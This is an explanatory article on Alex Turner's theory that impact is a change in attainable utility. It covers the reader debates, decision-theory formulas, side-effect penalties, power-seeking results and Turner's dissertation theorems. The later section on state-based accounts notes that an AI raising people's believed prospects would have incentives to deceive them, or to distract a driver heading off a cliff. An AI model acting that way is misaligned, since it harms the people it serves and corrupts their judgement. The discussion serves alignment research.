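# Attainable utility as a measure of impact, and how it differs from expected utility in embedded agents

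## Impact, utility and agents inside their environment

Attainable utility measures how well an agent can achieve a given goal from its present position. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed in 2018 and 2019 that an event has impact on an agent when it changes the agent's attainable utility. The proposal came from AI safety research but is meant to cover people as well. Attainable utility is closely related to an older idea, expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In simple models, attainable utility is one kind of expected utility. The relation is harder to state for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because what such an agent will get depends partly on its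 own future decisions, which it can only predict.

### What makes something a big deal

People constantly make quick judgements about how much events matter, without being able to say what they are working out. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, collects some of these judgements and looks for what they have in common. A traffic jam matters a great deal to a commuter who is running late and almost nothing to anyone else. If the Sun exploded, nearly everybody on Earth would be worse off, whatever they cared about, but a creature on a planet of some distant star would be unaffected. Expectations matter too. If people had grown up believing that the Sun was about to explode, the news that it will not would be enormous, whereas now the same fact moves no one. Turner concludes that impact depends on what an agent values and on its situation, and that it comes from a difference between things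 rather than from how they are in themselves. He then gives his readers fifteen minutes to find one sentence in everyday language that explains all the cases.

The obvious alternative to such a sentence is a list of things that matter, such as health, money, friends, a habitable planet and getting to work on time, but nobody could finish it. The list would also need rewriting for every agent with different concerns, and it would not explain why the things on it belong there. People manage without the list, so these problems may be tolerable for human purposes, but they make it hard in practice to tell a machine what to leave alone.

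### Side effects and the origin of the idea

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because nothing in its objective gives it a reason to go around. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then need others for shorting out an electrical socket, damaging the walls, and every other disruption the robot could cause in a large environment. The paper compares this difficulty to the frame problem, an old problem in artificial intelligence of how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes explicit lists of safety constraints as laborious to write and brittle.

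So researchers looked for a general penalty on changing things, one that would cover the vase and the socket without naming either. Amodei and colleagues consider several candidates and find problems with each. One candidate penalises the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start, but a robot under that penalty would resist every change, including those caused by nature or other people. A better one compares the world with how it would have gone had the robot stood still, though standing still is hardly passive for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Both proposals also need a measure of distance between states of the world, which depends on how those states are described. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as a continual change in it.

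Another candidate is empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can determine its future state. Empowerment usefully considers what an agent could do instead of what has changed, but it measures how precisely the agent can control outcomes, not how much those outcomes matter. For example, an agent that can cut the electricity to a million houses by pressing a button gets only one bit of empowerment from that button, because its only options are to press it or not.

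Turner had also reached an impasse by 2018. If an agent loses points for its effects on the world, it has a reason to stop the rest of the world, including people, from producing those effects. If the designer exempts effects that other agents produce, the agent has a reason to get others to produce them on its behalf. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, his post of that year, Turner concludes that the mistake was to think about effects on the world at all, and he starts from goals instead. He takes an intuitive definition of bad impact as a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals" and generalizes it, so that impact is any change in that ability. Making one paperclip then has little impact, since the maker keeps nearly all the energy and material needed for other projects, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact. Turner compares utility to the dollars a person has,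 and attainable utility, roughly, to the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting as well as possible.

The 2018 post makes a claim about what impact is, then makes a formal attempt to turn that claim into a safe design for an AI system. Turner asks readers to keep the two apart. The design became attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalises an AI agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested AUP in small simulated worlds. Turner developed the claim about impact fully in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a sequence of fifteen posts that he began under his username on the forum LessWrong in July 2019 and finished in 2020. The sequence has three parts, the first of which proposes no design. Its opening post sets out a question for each part: why people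 think some things are big deals, why capable goal-directed AI systems would by default have incentives to affect people catastrophically, and how one might build agents without those incentives.

Because the two are separate, the claim about impact could be right even if the penalty turned out to be useless. Turner has become less optimistic about the more ambitious uses of the penalty. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said that even if designers could control how much impact a powerful AI system may have, competing firms would come under pressure to allow more. His doubts there concern deployment and the framing of AI goals, not the account of why things matter to people. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the penalty.

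### Utility, policies and value

Defining "ability to achieve a goal" precisely requires terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses numerical rewards to learn how to act.

A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a higher number means that the agent prefers the outcome. The function represents a goal. It need not represent a selfish goal, or a sensible one. When the agent does not know which outcome an act $a$ will produce, the expected utility of the act is

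$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o),$$

that is, the utility of each outcome $o$ times the probability of that outcome given the act, added up over all outcomes. A coin toss that yields an outcome of utility 6 on heads and one of utility 0 on tails has an expected utility of 3. The same kind of average makes sense for a whole plan of action. It also makes sense for a state of belief: an agent can ask how well things will go on average, given everything it believes, its beliefs about its own conduct among them.

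Most goals take more than one act, and for these Turner and his co-authors use a standard model, the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
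- a discount factor $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent collects rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, its return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now. With $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting and the return is the sum of the rewards. The return scores a whole course of events with one number, so it serves as the utility in this model.

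A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The rule may name a single action for a state or give each action a probability. Once the policy is fixed, the agent's prospects from any state are fixed too, on average. This average is the on-policy value:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \text{actions chosen by } \pi \right].$$

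In words, it is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows the policy $\pi$ that it actually has. The optimal value is the highest on-policy value that any policy could give from the same state:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s).$$

It is the expected return from $s$ if every later choice is the best one. The action value $Q$ is a close relative. It takes a state and an action together, and gives the expected return if the agent takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

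$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s').$$

The optimal value of a state is therefore the action value of the best action available in it. The on-policy action value, $Q^{\pi}$, is the value of taking an action now and following $\pi$ from then on. Sutton and Barto (2018) introduce policies and value functions in the chapter on finite Markov decision processes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

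For example, a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it receives a reward of 1 immediately and the episode ends. If it goes right, it receives nothing on that step and 3 on the next, and then the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action value of going left is 1 and that of going right is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, so the optimal value $V^*$ at the fork is 2.7. A robot that always goes left has an on-policy value $V^{\pi}$ of 1 there, while one that tosses a fair coin has $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2.7 = 1.85$. Both robots have the same $V^*$ because they have the same options, but their $V^{\pi}$ differs because they will behave differently. If $\gamma$ were 0.3, the action value of going right would be only 0.9, and going left would be the best choice.

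In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues identify attainable utility with the optimal value function. This is a natural choice for a robot in a simulated world of a few dozen squares, but it is much less clear that it fits what a person means by "what can I still get?", since people know something about how they are likely to behave.

### Agents inside the world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on and reasons about. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant introduce the notion by contrasting two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold all of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself to play well. Emmy is playing real life. No screen or controller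 separates her from the world, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot carry a complete model of it, and she can reason about herself and alter herself. The Markov decision process suits Alexei because it separates the policy from the world, so one can try out every policy while the world stays the same. Emmy's choice is part of the world she is trying to predict, which makes it unclear what it would mean for her to compare the action she will take with those she will not. No one has a settled theory of how she should form beliefs about her own future decisions.

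### Maya's job offer

People are embedded agents, and the notions above can differ for them even in an ordinary situation. Maya has a job offer. If she replies by Friday, she gets the new job, worth 10 to her. Otherwise, she keeps her current job, worth 4. These utilities are on her own scale and include everything she cares about in a job. The offer is firm, and nothing outside her prevents her from replying. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so it makes no difference which day she replies, up to Friday.

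But Maya knows she procrastinates. She has missed deadlines before, including some that mattered to her, and she thinks there is a 30% chance she will reply in time. In the vocabulary above, one policy has her reply before Friday and another has her put it off until the offer lapses. Both are open to her, and the 30% reflects only her uncertainty about which one she will follow. She has no doubts about the employer or about what either job is worth to her that would affect this estimate.

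## Impact as a change in what an agent can attain

Turner answers his own exercise by saying that people judge how much an event matters by asking, "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" This ability is attainable utility. Suppose the company withdraws Maya's offer after all. She is left with her current job, and the impact on her is the drop in her prospects. The size of the drop depends on whether those prospects already accounted for her habit of putting things off, which Turner's question doesn't specify.

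### Ability and belief

The sentence also leaves open whether impact depends on the facts or on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the company withdraws the offer on Tuesday and Maya reads the email on Wednesday. Her chance of the new job ends on Tuesday, but she has no reason to feel anything until the next day. When readers pressed Turner for a more exact statement, he said that an event feels like a big deal to people when it changes their belief about how well they can get what they want. On this version, the impact on Maya comes on Wednesday. An account of why things feel like big deals has to depend on what she knows, though in ordinary English we can still say the company harmed her on Tuesday.

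Defining impact in terms of beliefs also explains why old facts can matter when people discover them. In one of Turner's thought experiments, people on Earth learn that someone is torturing humans on a distant planet called Iniron. One reader had guessed nearly the right definition of impact but could not fit this case to it, because Iniron was there all along and the discovery changed nothing on it. But the discovery does change what people on Earth believe about how well things can go by their own values. In another thought experiment, the reader imagines being stuck in a maze with the sole goal of reaching a grey tile. One reader replied that he would feel no setback unless he had believed he could reach the tile. Turner accepted the criticism and explained that he had forgotten to mention the rules, under which the tile was reachable at the start.

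Impact in this sense has a direction and a size. One reader suggested measuring the size as a percentage of the utility the agent had expected. Another pointed out that a fall in utility from 100 to 1 would then count as 99% and a later fall from 1 to 0 as 100%, though the agent should try much harder to prevent the first. Percentages are also unsuitable because utility scales have no natural zero. Adding 50 to every number on Maya's scale would change every percentage but not her preferences or the difference of 6 between her two jobs.

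The meaning of "want" is less clear. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, which drives an animal to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and an animal can lose one and keep the other. Turner imagined losing each. Never liking anything again seemed terrible to him, but not the worst possible loss, since he also cares about the world apart from his own enjoyment. Losing the capacity to want seemed more like losing the ability to carry out plans. Good things might still happen to him, but his own actions would be unlikely to bring them about. He admitted that these comparisons relied on a further notion, preference. A utility function represents preferences, so "want" in his sentence is probably best read as preference.

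### Value impact and objective impact

Some events matter to almost any agent they reach, while others matter only to agents with particular goals. *Value Impact*, the second post in Turner's sequence, illustrates the difference with a story about Pebblehoarders, robots on the planet Pebblia who care about collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which every Pebblehoarder knows are worthless. This is a catastrophe for a Pebblehoarder, at least if it does not know how to make more pebbles. Humans would have no reason to mind, except for the sake of their relations with the robots. Similarly, the torture on Iniron horrifies humans but leaves a Pebblehoarder indifferent, because no pebbles are at stake. Turner calls this kind of impact, which matters to agents with similar goals, value impact.

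A meteor that strikes Earth has objective impact, which matters to agents with almost any goal. It is a disaster both for a human on Earth and for a visiting Pebblehoarder, since a destroyed robot cannot hoard pebbles. A Pebblehoarder at home on Pebblia loses nothing, while a human there would still grieve. The impact is therefore objective in the sense that it does not depend on what the agent wants, although it does depend on where the agent is. Similarly, finding $100 helps the finder whatever their goals, but it does nothing for the rest of the universe.

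Most events have both kinds of impact. A promotion may bring work that a person cares about, which is value impact, and more cash, which is objective impact because cash is useful for many purposes. Turner writes the total impact as the sum of the two, but he gives no way to measure either, so the equation is a way to sort the reasons an event matters. A large objective impact does not reduce the value impact. If Mary gets a raise and hears on the same day that Bob likes her, both are good news.

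One reader doubted that the distinction was robust, because Turner had not said what share of agents an event must affect to count as objectively impactful. Turner replied that an exact line was unnecessary because any natural event affects either a very small or a very large share of possible agents. He thought only a contrived event would fall in between, such as a device shutting down exactly those agents whose goals begin with a 0 when written in computer code.

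Another reader's example suggests that the two kinds of impact are better treated as the ends of a scale. Getting into a PhD program at Berkeley had felt important to him, though he did not value being a student there for its own sake, and a place in the program would not have helped just anyone. It helped him because he wanted to learn about AI alignment and spend time with friends in the area. He compared it to a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops. The voucher is not a contrived example, and it is useful to people with many different goals and useless to people with many others. Treating the two kinds as a scale does not change the definition of impact, because for any one agent there is only one change in attainable utility to consider.

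Objective impact also depends on circumstances. Another comment on *Value Impact* points out that cash would be worthless on Pebblia if the locals traded only pebbles. Turner agrees that resources matter because of what they make possible, which varies from place to place. A further comment connects objective impact with convergent instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue as means. An agent that considers every outcome equally good would not mind even the meteor. Turner sets such agents aside because they would not do much and he expects them to be rare among possible agents on any reasonable way of counting.

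### The argument against state-based accounts

Turner had noticed that almost all earlier writing on the subject treated impact as a change in the world, as the proposals to measure the distance between two of its states do. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that this was a mistake. The argument uses the notion of an ontology, meaning the kinds of things that an agent takes the world to contain. One person's ontology may have cars and wheels in it, and a physicist's may have oxygen molecules as well. A simple state-based account measures how much these things change, for example how far particles move, or how many objects stop being what they were, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. The argument has five premises:

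1. If the feeling of impact depended directly on the details of the world's state, it would depend on them either in a way that varies with the person's ontology or in a way that does not.
2. If it varied with the ontology, confusion about what things are made of would confuse people's sense of impact. But someone who has no idea what anything is made of would feel the same about a $20,000 bonus as someone who knows physics.
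3. If it did not vary with the ontology, an ontological crisis, in which a person's whole picture of the world breaks down, would leave the sense of impact alone. But during such a crisis people become very unsure what matters.
4. Some enormous changes of state do not matter to anyone. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach is one.
5. When objects or states do matter to people, they matter because of what they mean for getting what people want.

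Turner concludes that attainable utility is the simplest explanation of the feeling of impact, and that the state of the world adds nothing to this explanation. He grants that something must be physically different for an event to matter. He compares this to a calculator, whose output depends on its physical state even though the sum it computes is not about that state.

The bonus example is evidence only against accounts of impact that describe the world at the level of physics. Turner asks the reader to imagine receiving the money twice, once without knowing what things are made of, and predicts that it will feel the same both times. It probably would for most people. But someone who knows nothing of atoms still knows about money, rent and employers, and the bonus changes facts about those. A defender of the view that impact is a change in the state of the world can describe that state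 in these everyday terms. This also avoids the choice in the first premise, since the feeling could depend on a person's everyday ontology and not on the theory of matter behind it. Testing this version would require removing the person's concept of money. The bonus would then presumably feel like nothing, but the person would also no longer see what it made possible, so the result would fit both accounts.

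Another exercise in the post gives better evidence against the everyday version. In 2018 Turner had proposed that impact is closely related to changes in the identity of objects, and he now spends three minutes listing cases that this rule gets wrong. They include losing one's keys, failing an important exam and having one's heart broken. Lost keys are still keys, so the rule misses the impact of losing them. To extend the rule to cover location, a defender would need a reason to count this change and ignore all the other times things move. The obvious reason is that the owner can no longer get into the house.

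The premise about ontological crises is the least secure of the five. Turner's example is someone who reads a physics textbook and decides that love cannot exist because there are only particles. Turner had such a crisis two years before writing the post, and he remembers being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. He thinks people in this condition cannot connect their new picture of the world with anything they value, so they do not know whether there is any utility to attain. But one person's memory is weak evidence, and a defender of a state-based account can explain it too. If the things in a person's ontology carry weights for how much the person cares about them, someone who loses track of the weights will also be unsure about impact.

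In a comment on Turner's post, Kaj Sotala questioned whether most ontological crises affect people's values. He suspects that people at core want certain feelings, such as being loved or safe, and that these depend on patterns in experience that a new theory of matter doesn't change. People then rebuild their ontology to serve the values they already had. He gives the example of American property law, under which landowners once owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aircraft made this impractical, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Turner liked the idea but could not see how people would know which new ontology serves their values if the crisis has left those values undefined. If Sotala is right, most crises should leave the sense of impact intact, and Turner's own crisis was unusual.

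Sotala's other example supports Turner's account. A person may think of a stack of money fifty steps away as "within reach", whether it is in front of them or behind, because they can get it and spend it either way. Money on the moon is out of reach, and moving it to Alpha Centauri would be a vast physical change but would make no difference to what the person can buy.

The unreachable stars are a similar case, and they do not matter to people because nobody's goals depend on how they are arranged. Distance cannot be the whole reason, since Iniron may be just as unreachable and people care a great deal about the torture there. Ricardo Meneghin, also commenting on TurnTrout's post, rejected the stars example. He asked how anyone knows that rearranging the stars is a huge change, since only an infinitely powerful computer could compare complete descriptions of the universe. Real agents use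 internal representations, and a useful one gives little weight to things that do not affect the agent's utility, such as the air the agent displaces as it moves. The distance between two states in such a representation would match people's intuitions about what matters.

This is the best defence of the state-based account, but it takes the weights from the agent's utility, which is what Turner says impact is about. He anticipated a version of this defence, in which impact concerns people's ability to reach various states of the world, weighted by how much they care about each, and he calls it his own theory "with extra steps". But the two accounts are not quite equivalent. Two states can differ greatly in things an agent cares about and still be equally good for it overall. The distance between them is then large, but moving from one to the other leaves attainable utility unchanged. People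 who think such a move is a big deal have a reason to keep the state-based account.

It is also doubtful that anyone held the view the argument attacks. Turner concedes in his notes that no one had proposed state-based accounts as explanations of human intuition; researchers had proposed them as ways to make AI systems safer. Daniel Filan asked him why one should start from the English word "impact" at all, and suggested collecting situations in which an AI system might have an undesirably high impact and generalizing from those. Turner answered that he had chosen his approach mostly for exposition, and that people who discuss test cases before agreeing on what they want tend to mix up different concerns. Another commenter, riceissa, noted that measuring states has the practical advantage of not requiring a detailed understanding of human values. Turner's argument does not count against that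 advantage, because it is not a design proposal.

John Wentworth's comment on the post raises a problem for basing attainable utility on either the actual state of the world or a person's beliefs. He points out that a utility function takes its inputs from an agent's model of the world, which may include things that don't exist. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. No measurement of the world's actual state could capture what they care about. But if attainable utility depends on their beliefs, anything that would convince them that the ghosts are happy raises it. This correctly describes how such people feel, but an AI system with the goal of raising their attainable utility would have an incentive to deceive them. TurnTrout agreed and added a worse case, in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and would realize it after a moment's thought.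 An AI system with the goal of keeping the person's estimate of their prospects high would have a reason to distract them.

### Is the claim a tautology?

The central claim is that a "big deal" is something that affects a person's ability to get what they want. One reader struggled to see how anything could count against this, since it seemed true by definition. Turner agreed that "the claim is tautological, after all", but thought it was worth stating because researchers had overlooked it. As an example, he cited a blog post on relative reachability, a rival way of measuring an AI system's impact. The post defined a side effect as an unnecessary disruption of the agent's environment. On Turner's account, breaking a vase is a side effect because people would find it hard to repair the vase.

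Turner granted too much, though. He also describes his theory as the explanation of people's intuitions, and when he finished the sequence he was 95% confident that it describes how people feel impact, which would make no sense if the theory were only a tautology. His reply fits only one of his two claims. The claim that an event is important to someone if it changes how well they can get what they want is close to a definition. But he also claims that this quantity determines whether something feels like a big deal to people. That is a claim about psychology, and it would be false if people regularly felt that something was a big deal while knowing that it left their prospects unchanged.

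In the notes to the opening post of *Reframing Impact*, Turner asks readers who have a different conception of impact to set it aside and try to grasp the one he means. That is a fair way to introduce a concept. But once readers have agreed to look for one particular feeling, their reports that it follows attainable utility are weaker evidence about what people in general find important.

### The taxi driver

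A reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose customer announces a destination. The address greatly affects what the driver will do for the next half hour, but no address is better or worse for him than another. Turner replied that hearing the address doesn't change the driver's attainable utility, and that the driver would feel he had learned something but would feel no impact. He agreed that one can study how much plans change, but said that this was not his subject. The reader was not satisfied, because he had thought "impact" meant exactly that. He said that some changes in a person's life are changes of quality that need not make it better or worse. He would have accepted an account of how people can get what they want, but he objected to "how well" because it reduces everything to a single number.

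The disagreement is partly about a word, because an event can change a person's plans and their prospects by different amounts, and both quantities deserve a name. The taxi driver is also a mild example, because few people would call an address a big deal. A harder case for Turner would be a woman whose employer moves her to a city she likes exactly as much as her own. She will lose friends, make others, and live in a different house. Most people would call this a big deal, although her attainable utility is unchanged. Turner could answer that she has several goals, and that the move sets back some and advances others, and she feels each change separately. That answer is plausible, but it gives up the idea that a single number accounts for the feeling.

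### The value of information

Another suggestion from the same discussion was that an event feels impactful when a person's mental heuristics assign it a high value of information. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn the information before choosing. Suppose the taxi driver knows that his customer wants either the station or the airport, with equal probability, and that he earns 20 if he drives to the right place and nothing otherwise. If he had to guess, he would expect to earn 10. If he hears the address first, he will earn 20, so the address is worth 10 to him. But he knows from the start that the customer will tell him, so he already expects to earn 20. Hearing "the station" therefore doesn't change his attainable utility, even though the information is worth 10.

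Someone who thinks that the address has impact may therefore prefer the value of information as a measure, but it fails badly in other cases. When a man learns that an old friend has died abroad, the news may not improve any decision he has to make. It then has no value as information, though it may be the worst news he hears all year. The measure also cannot separate good news from bad, because an agent calculates the value of information before learning what the information is, and the value of free information that the agent can ignore is never negative. Impact can feel like a blow or a relief, so its measure must be able to go down as well as up. Argument can settle this objection in favor of Turner's account, unless the heuristics in question are so inaccurate that the value of information no longer explains much.

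### The neutral planet

A reader proposed a case in which you learn that something destroyed a planet of aliens long ago. Some of the aliens had lives full of joy and others suffered badly, in proportions that cancel out exactly by your own moral standards. You could not have affected what happened, and the news changes neither your best course of action nor your expected utility, but the reader said that it still feels like a big deal. He thought that the human sense of impact is a proxy for how much an event affects people's values and their ability to achieve them, and that a sufficiently contrived case can trigger that sense even when the quantity it tracks has not changed.

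Turner replied that under those assumptions it did not feel impactful to him, only like learning a new fact. Neither seems likely to persuade the other. Turner can say that the reader has failed to imagine real neutrality and still partly counts billions of deaths as a loss. The reader can say that Turner has trained himself to notice only the feeling his theory describes. If the reader is right, attainable utility may explain why people have a sense of impact without describing exactly when they feel it. This would weaken Turner's psychological claim without refuting it, since a good proxy would still match the theory in most ordinary cases.

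Some readers also disagreed with Turner about his own examples. The reader who raised the taxi driver imagined growing up expecting the Sun to explode, like the people in Turner's story, and then learning that it would not. He felt little at the news, because he could not have done anything about the Sun and life would have gone on as usual until the end. He suggested that members of a doomsday cult who outlive its date wonder what to do next rather than celebrate. Turner found this so puzzling that he suspected a misunderstanding. He had tried the first part of the sequence on about twenty people, and the intuitions had worked for them, but he acknowledged that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him. Their responses show that other people share the feeling he describes, but the group is far too small to establish how common the other reactions are.

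## How attainable utility is calculated and how it relates to expected utility

Turner asks how an event changes someone's ability to get what they want. The answer can be a number only if that ability has one. He gave it one in 2018, in a formula about an agent that takes an action, observes something, takes another action, and so on. A utility function $u$ scores everything that happens from time $t$, when the agent does the calculation, and $p$ is the agent's own model of what it will observe next, given everything so far. Turner writes the attainable utility as one long nested expression. Built up a step at a time instead, the attainable utility $Q_m(h,a)$ of taking action $a$ after the history $h$ is

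$$Q_0(h,a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid h,a)\, u(hao), \qquad Q_m(h,a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid h,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{m-1}(hao,\, a').$$

Here $hao$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $a$ and the observation $o$. Each sum is an average over what the agent might observe next, and the maximum represents the agent's best choice after seeing it. Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and best choices expectimax. The number $m$ sets how many further steps the agent looks ahead.

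Suppose a student wants a book by Friday. Getting it by then is worth 1 to her, and any other outcome is worth 0. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the shop has it. If it is sold out, the shop can order a copy, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time. To calculate the attainable utility of going to the shop, we work backwards from her last choice. If the book is on the shelf, her best choice is to buy it, which yields 1. If it is sold out, her best choice is to order it, which yields 0.5. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an attainable utility of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If she stays at home and orders the book tomorrow, again with a 50% chance of it arriving in time, her attainable utility is only 0.5.

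The maximum comes inside the average because the student decides what to do after she has seen the shelf. If she had to choose between buying and ordering before leaving home, the best she could expect would be 0.6. With a horizon of $m = 0$, the calculation stops when she sees the shelf, before she can buy anything, so both plans are worth 0. The calculation uses her own probabilities, so the result is 0.8 even if the shop has closed without her knowing.

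The formula also fits Turner's contrast between the dollars a person has and those the person could still get. A retired man with $50,000 in the bank and no way to earn more can add few dollars to what he has. A young dentist with no savings is in the opposite position. If she spends $2,000 on a training course, she immediately has fewer dollars, but the amount she could earn over the next year may go up. The formula captures this contrast because $u$ scores only what happens from time $t$ onwards. The past still matters indirectly because the agent's predictions depend on the whole history, so money in the bank counts for what it will earn or buy.

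Turner wrote the formula for an artificial agent and modelled it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. He noticed only months later how similar it was to the action value $Q^*$ in reinforcement learning. Some of his choices do not suit people. His utility function scores the agent's own actions and observations, so a person with such a function could mind hearing about the torture on Iniron but not the torture itself. He also set the utility of everything after the agent's shutdown to 0, so an agent that is switched off has no attainable utility for any goal. But many people care what happens to their children after they die. The version for Markov decision processes avoids both problems because it can assign rewards to states of the world, including states in which the agent no longer exists.

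### Counting visits to states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write the optimal value in a way that separates what an agent can do from what it wants. They let the reward depend only on the state the agent is in, so a goal is a list $\mathbf{r}$ with one number for each state. A policy followed from state $s$ also gives a list with one number for each state, the visit vector

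$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ has a 1 in the place of the state the agent is in at time $t$ and 0 everywhere else. Each entry is the number of time steps the agent expects to spend in that state, with later steps counting for less. To get the value of the policy, one multiplies each entry by the reward for that state and adds up the results, which gives $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s} \cdot \mathbf{r}$. If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of all visit vectors available from $s$, the optimal value is

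$$V^*(s) = \max_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{r}.$$

One of Turner's examples has three states. The agent can go from state 1 to either state 2 or state 3, where it then stays forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that goes to state 2 spends one step in state 1 and then $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ discounted step in state 2, so its visit vector is $(1, 1, 0)$. If it goes to state 3 instead, the vector is $(1, 0, 1)$. An agent that starts in state 2 can only have the vector $(0, 2, 0)$, and one that starts in state 3 can only have $(0, 0, 2)$.

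Suppose that state 1 gives no reward, state 2 gives 3 and state 3 gives 1. The attainable utility in state 1 is then 3, because the best the agent can do is go to state 2. If a landslide blocks the way to state 2 before the agent leaves, only the vector $(1, 0, 1)$ remains and the attainable utility falls to 1. The impact of the landslide on this agent is a loss of 2, but an agent that wanted only to be in state 3 would lose nothing.

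If there is no landslide and the agent goes to state 2 as planned, its optimal value rises from 3 to 6 because the reward is no longer a step away, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Measuring an event's impact with optimal values therefore requires comparing the agent's optimal value after the event with what it would have been at the same moment without the event.

### The attainable utility landscape

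The visit vectors are the same for every goal, so they can be used to calculate the attainable utility of goals the agent does not have. Turner calls the attainable utilities of all goals together the attainable utility landscape. In his example, people looking for a place to settle check for drinking water, fertile soil and goods to trade, each of which affects how well they could achieve some goal from there. When the sea floods a forest, the attainable utility of survival falls for the deer and rises for the fish. Turner proposes starting with what agents can do, whereas people usually think first of the state of the world and then of what they can do in it.

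In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that the attainable utility landscape and the dynamics of the environment determine each other in a finite deterministic Markov decision process, where each action leads to one definite next state. Anyone who knows where each action leads can calculate the optimal value of any state for any goal. Conversely, anyone who knows the optimal values can work out how the states connect, and it is enough to know them for as many suitable goals as there are states.

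The three-state example shows how the reconstruction works. Each row of this table has a goal that gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the others. The discount factor is still 0.5.

| Goal | Optimal value in state 1 | Optimal value in state 2 | Optimal value in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be in state 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Be in state 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who has only this table and the discount factor can draw the map. For the goal of being in state 2, an agent already there can attain 2, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 on every step, so the agent must be able to stay in state 2. If it had to leave and could come back every second step, the value would be only 4/3. The same goal has a value of 1 in state 1. Each step of distance halves the value, so state 2 must be one step away from state 1. The 0 in state 3 means that no route leads from there to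 state 2. The other rows work in the same way. The table determines everything about the map except what the actions are called and whether two actions have the same result.

The dissertation also proves that no two goals have the same optimal values in every state, so someone who knows the dynamics and how well an agent could do from each state can work out the agent's goal. The reward of a state is its optimal value minus the discounted optimal value of the best next state. In the earlier example, the optimal values of the three states are 3, 6 and 2, so the reward in state 2 is $6 - 0.5 \times 6 = 3$, which matches the reward used there.

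These results support Turner's view that one can think about the world in terms of attainable utility without losing information. They do not show that attainable utility is more basic than the state of the world, because the translation works in both directions. A defender of a state-based account of impact could use the same theorem to rewrite every claim about attainable utility as a claim about states and goals. The theorem also covers only small, deterministic worlds, so it does not apply to Maya's, where the same action can have different results on different days.

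The dissertation also shows that if one picks a reward function at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two given states have exactly equal optimal values is zero. For almost every goal, then, moving to a different state changes attainable utility at least slightly. The taxi driver can still be indifferent to which address he hears, because people's goals are unlike random reward functions, which give every street corner its own value. A driver who wants to earn money ignores nearly everything that distinguishes one street from another, so two addresses can easily be equally good for him.

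The landscape also makes opportunity cost easy to describe. When the agent moves from state 1 to state 3, its attainable utility for being in state 3 rises from 1 to 2, while its attainable utility for being in state 2 falls from 1 to 0. Turner proves that an environment allows attainable utility to rise for one goal and fall for another if and only if some state offers more than one visit vector, which means the agent has a meaningful choice there.

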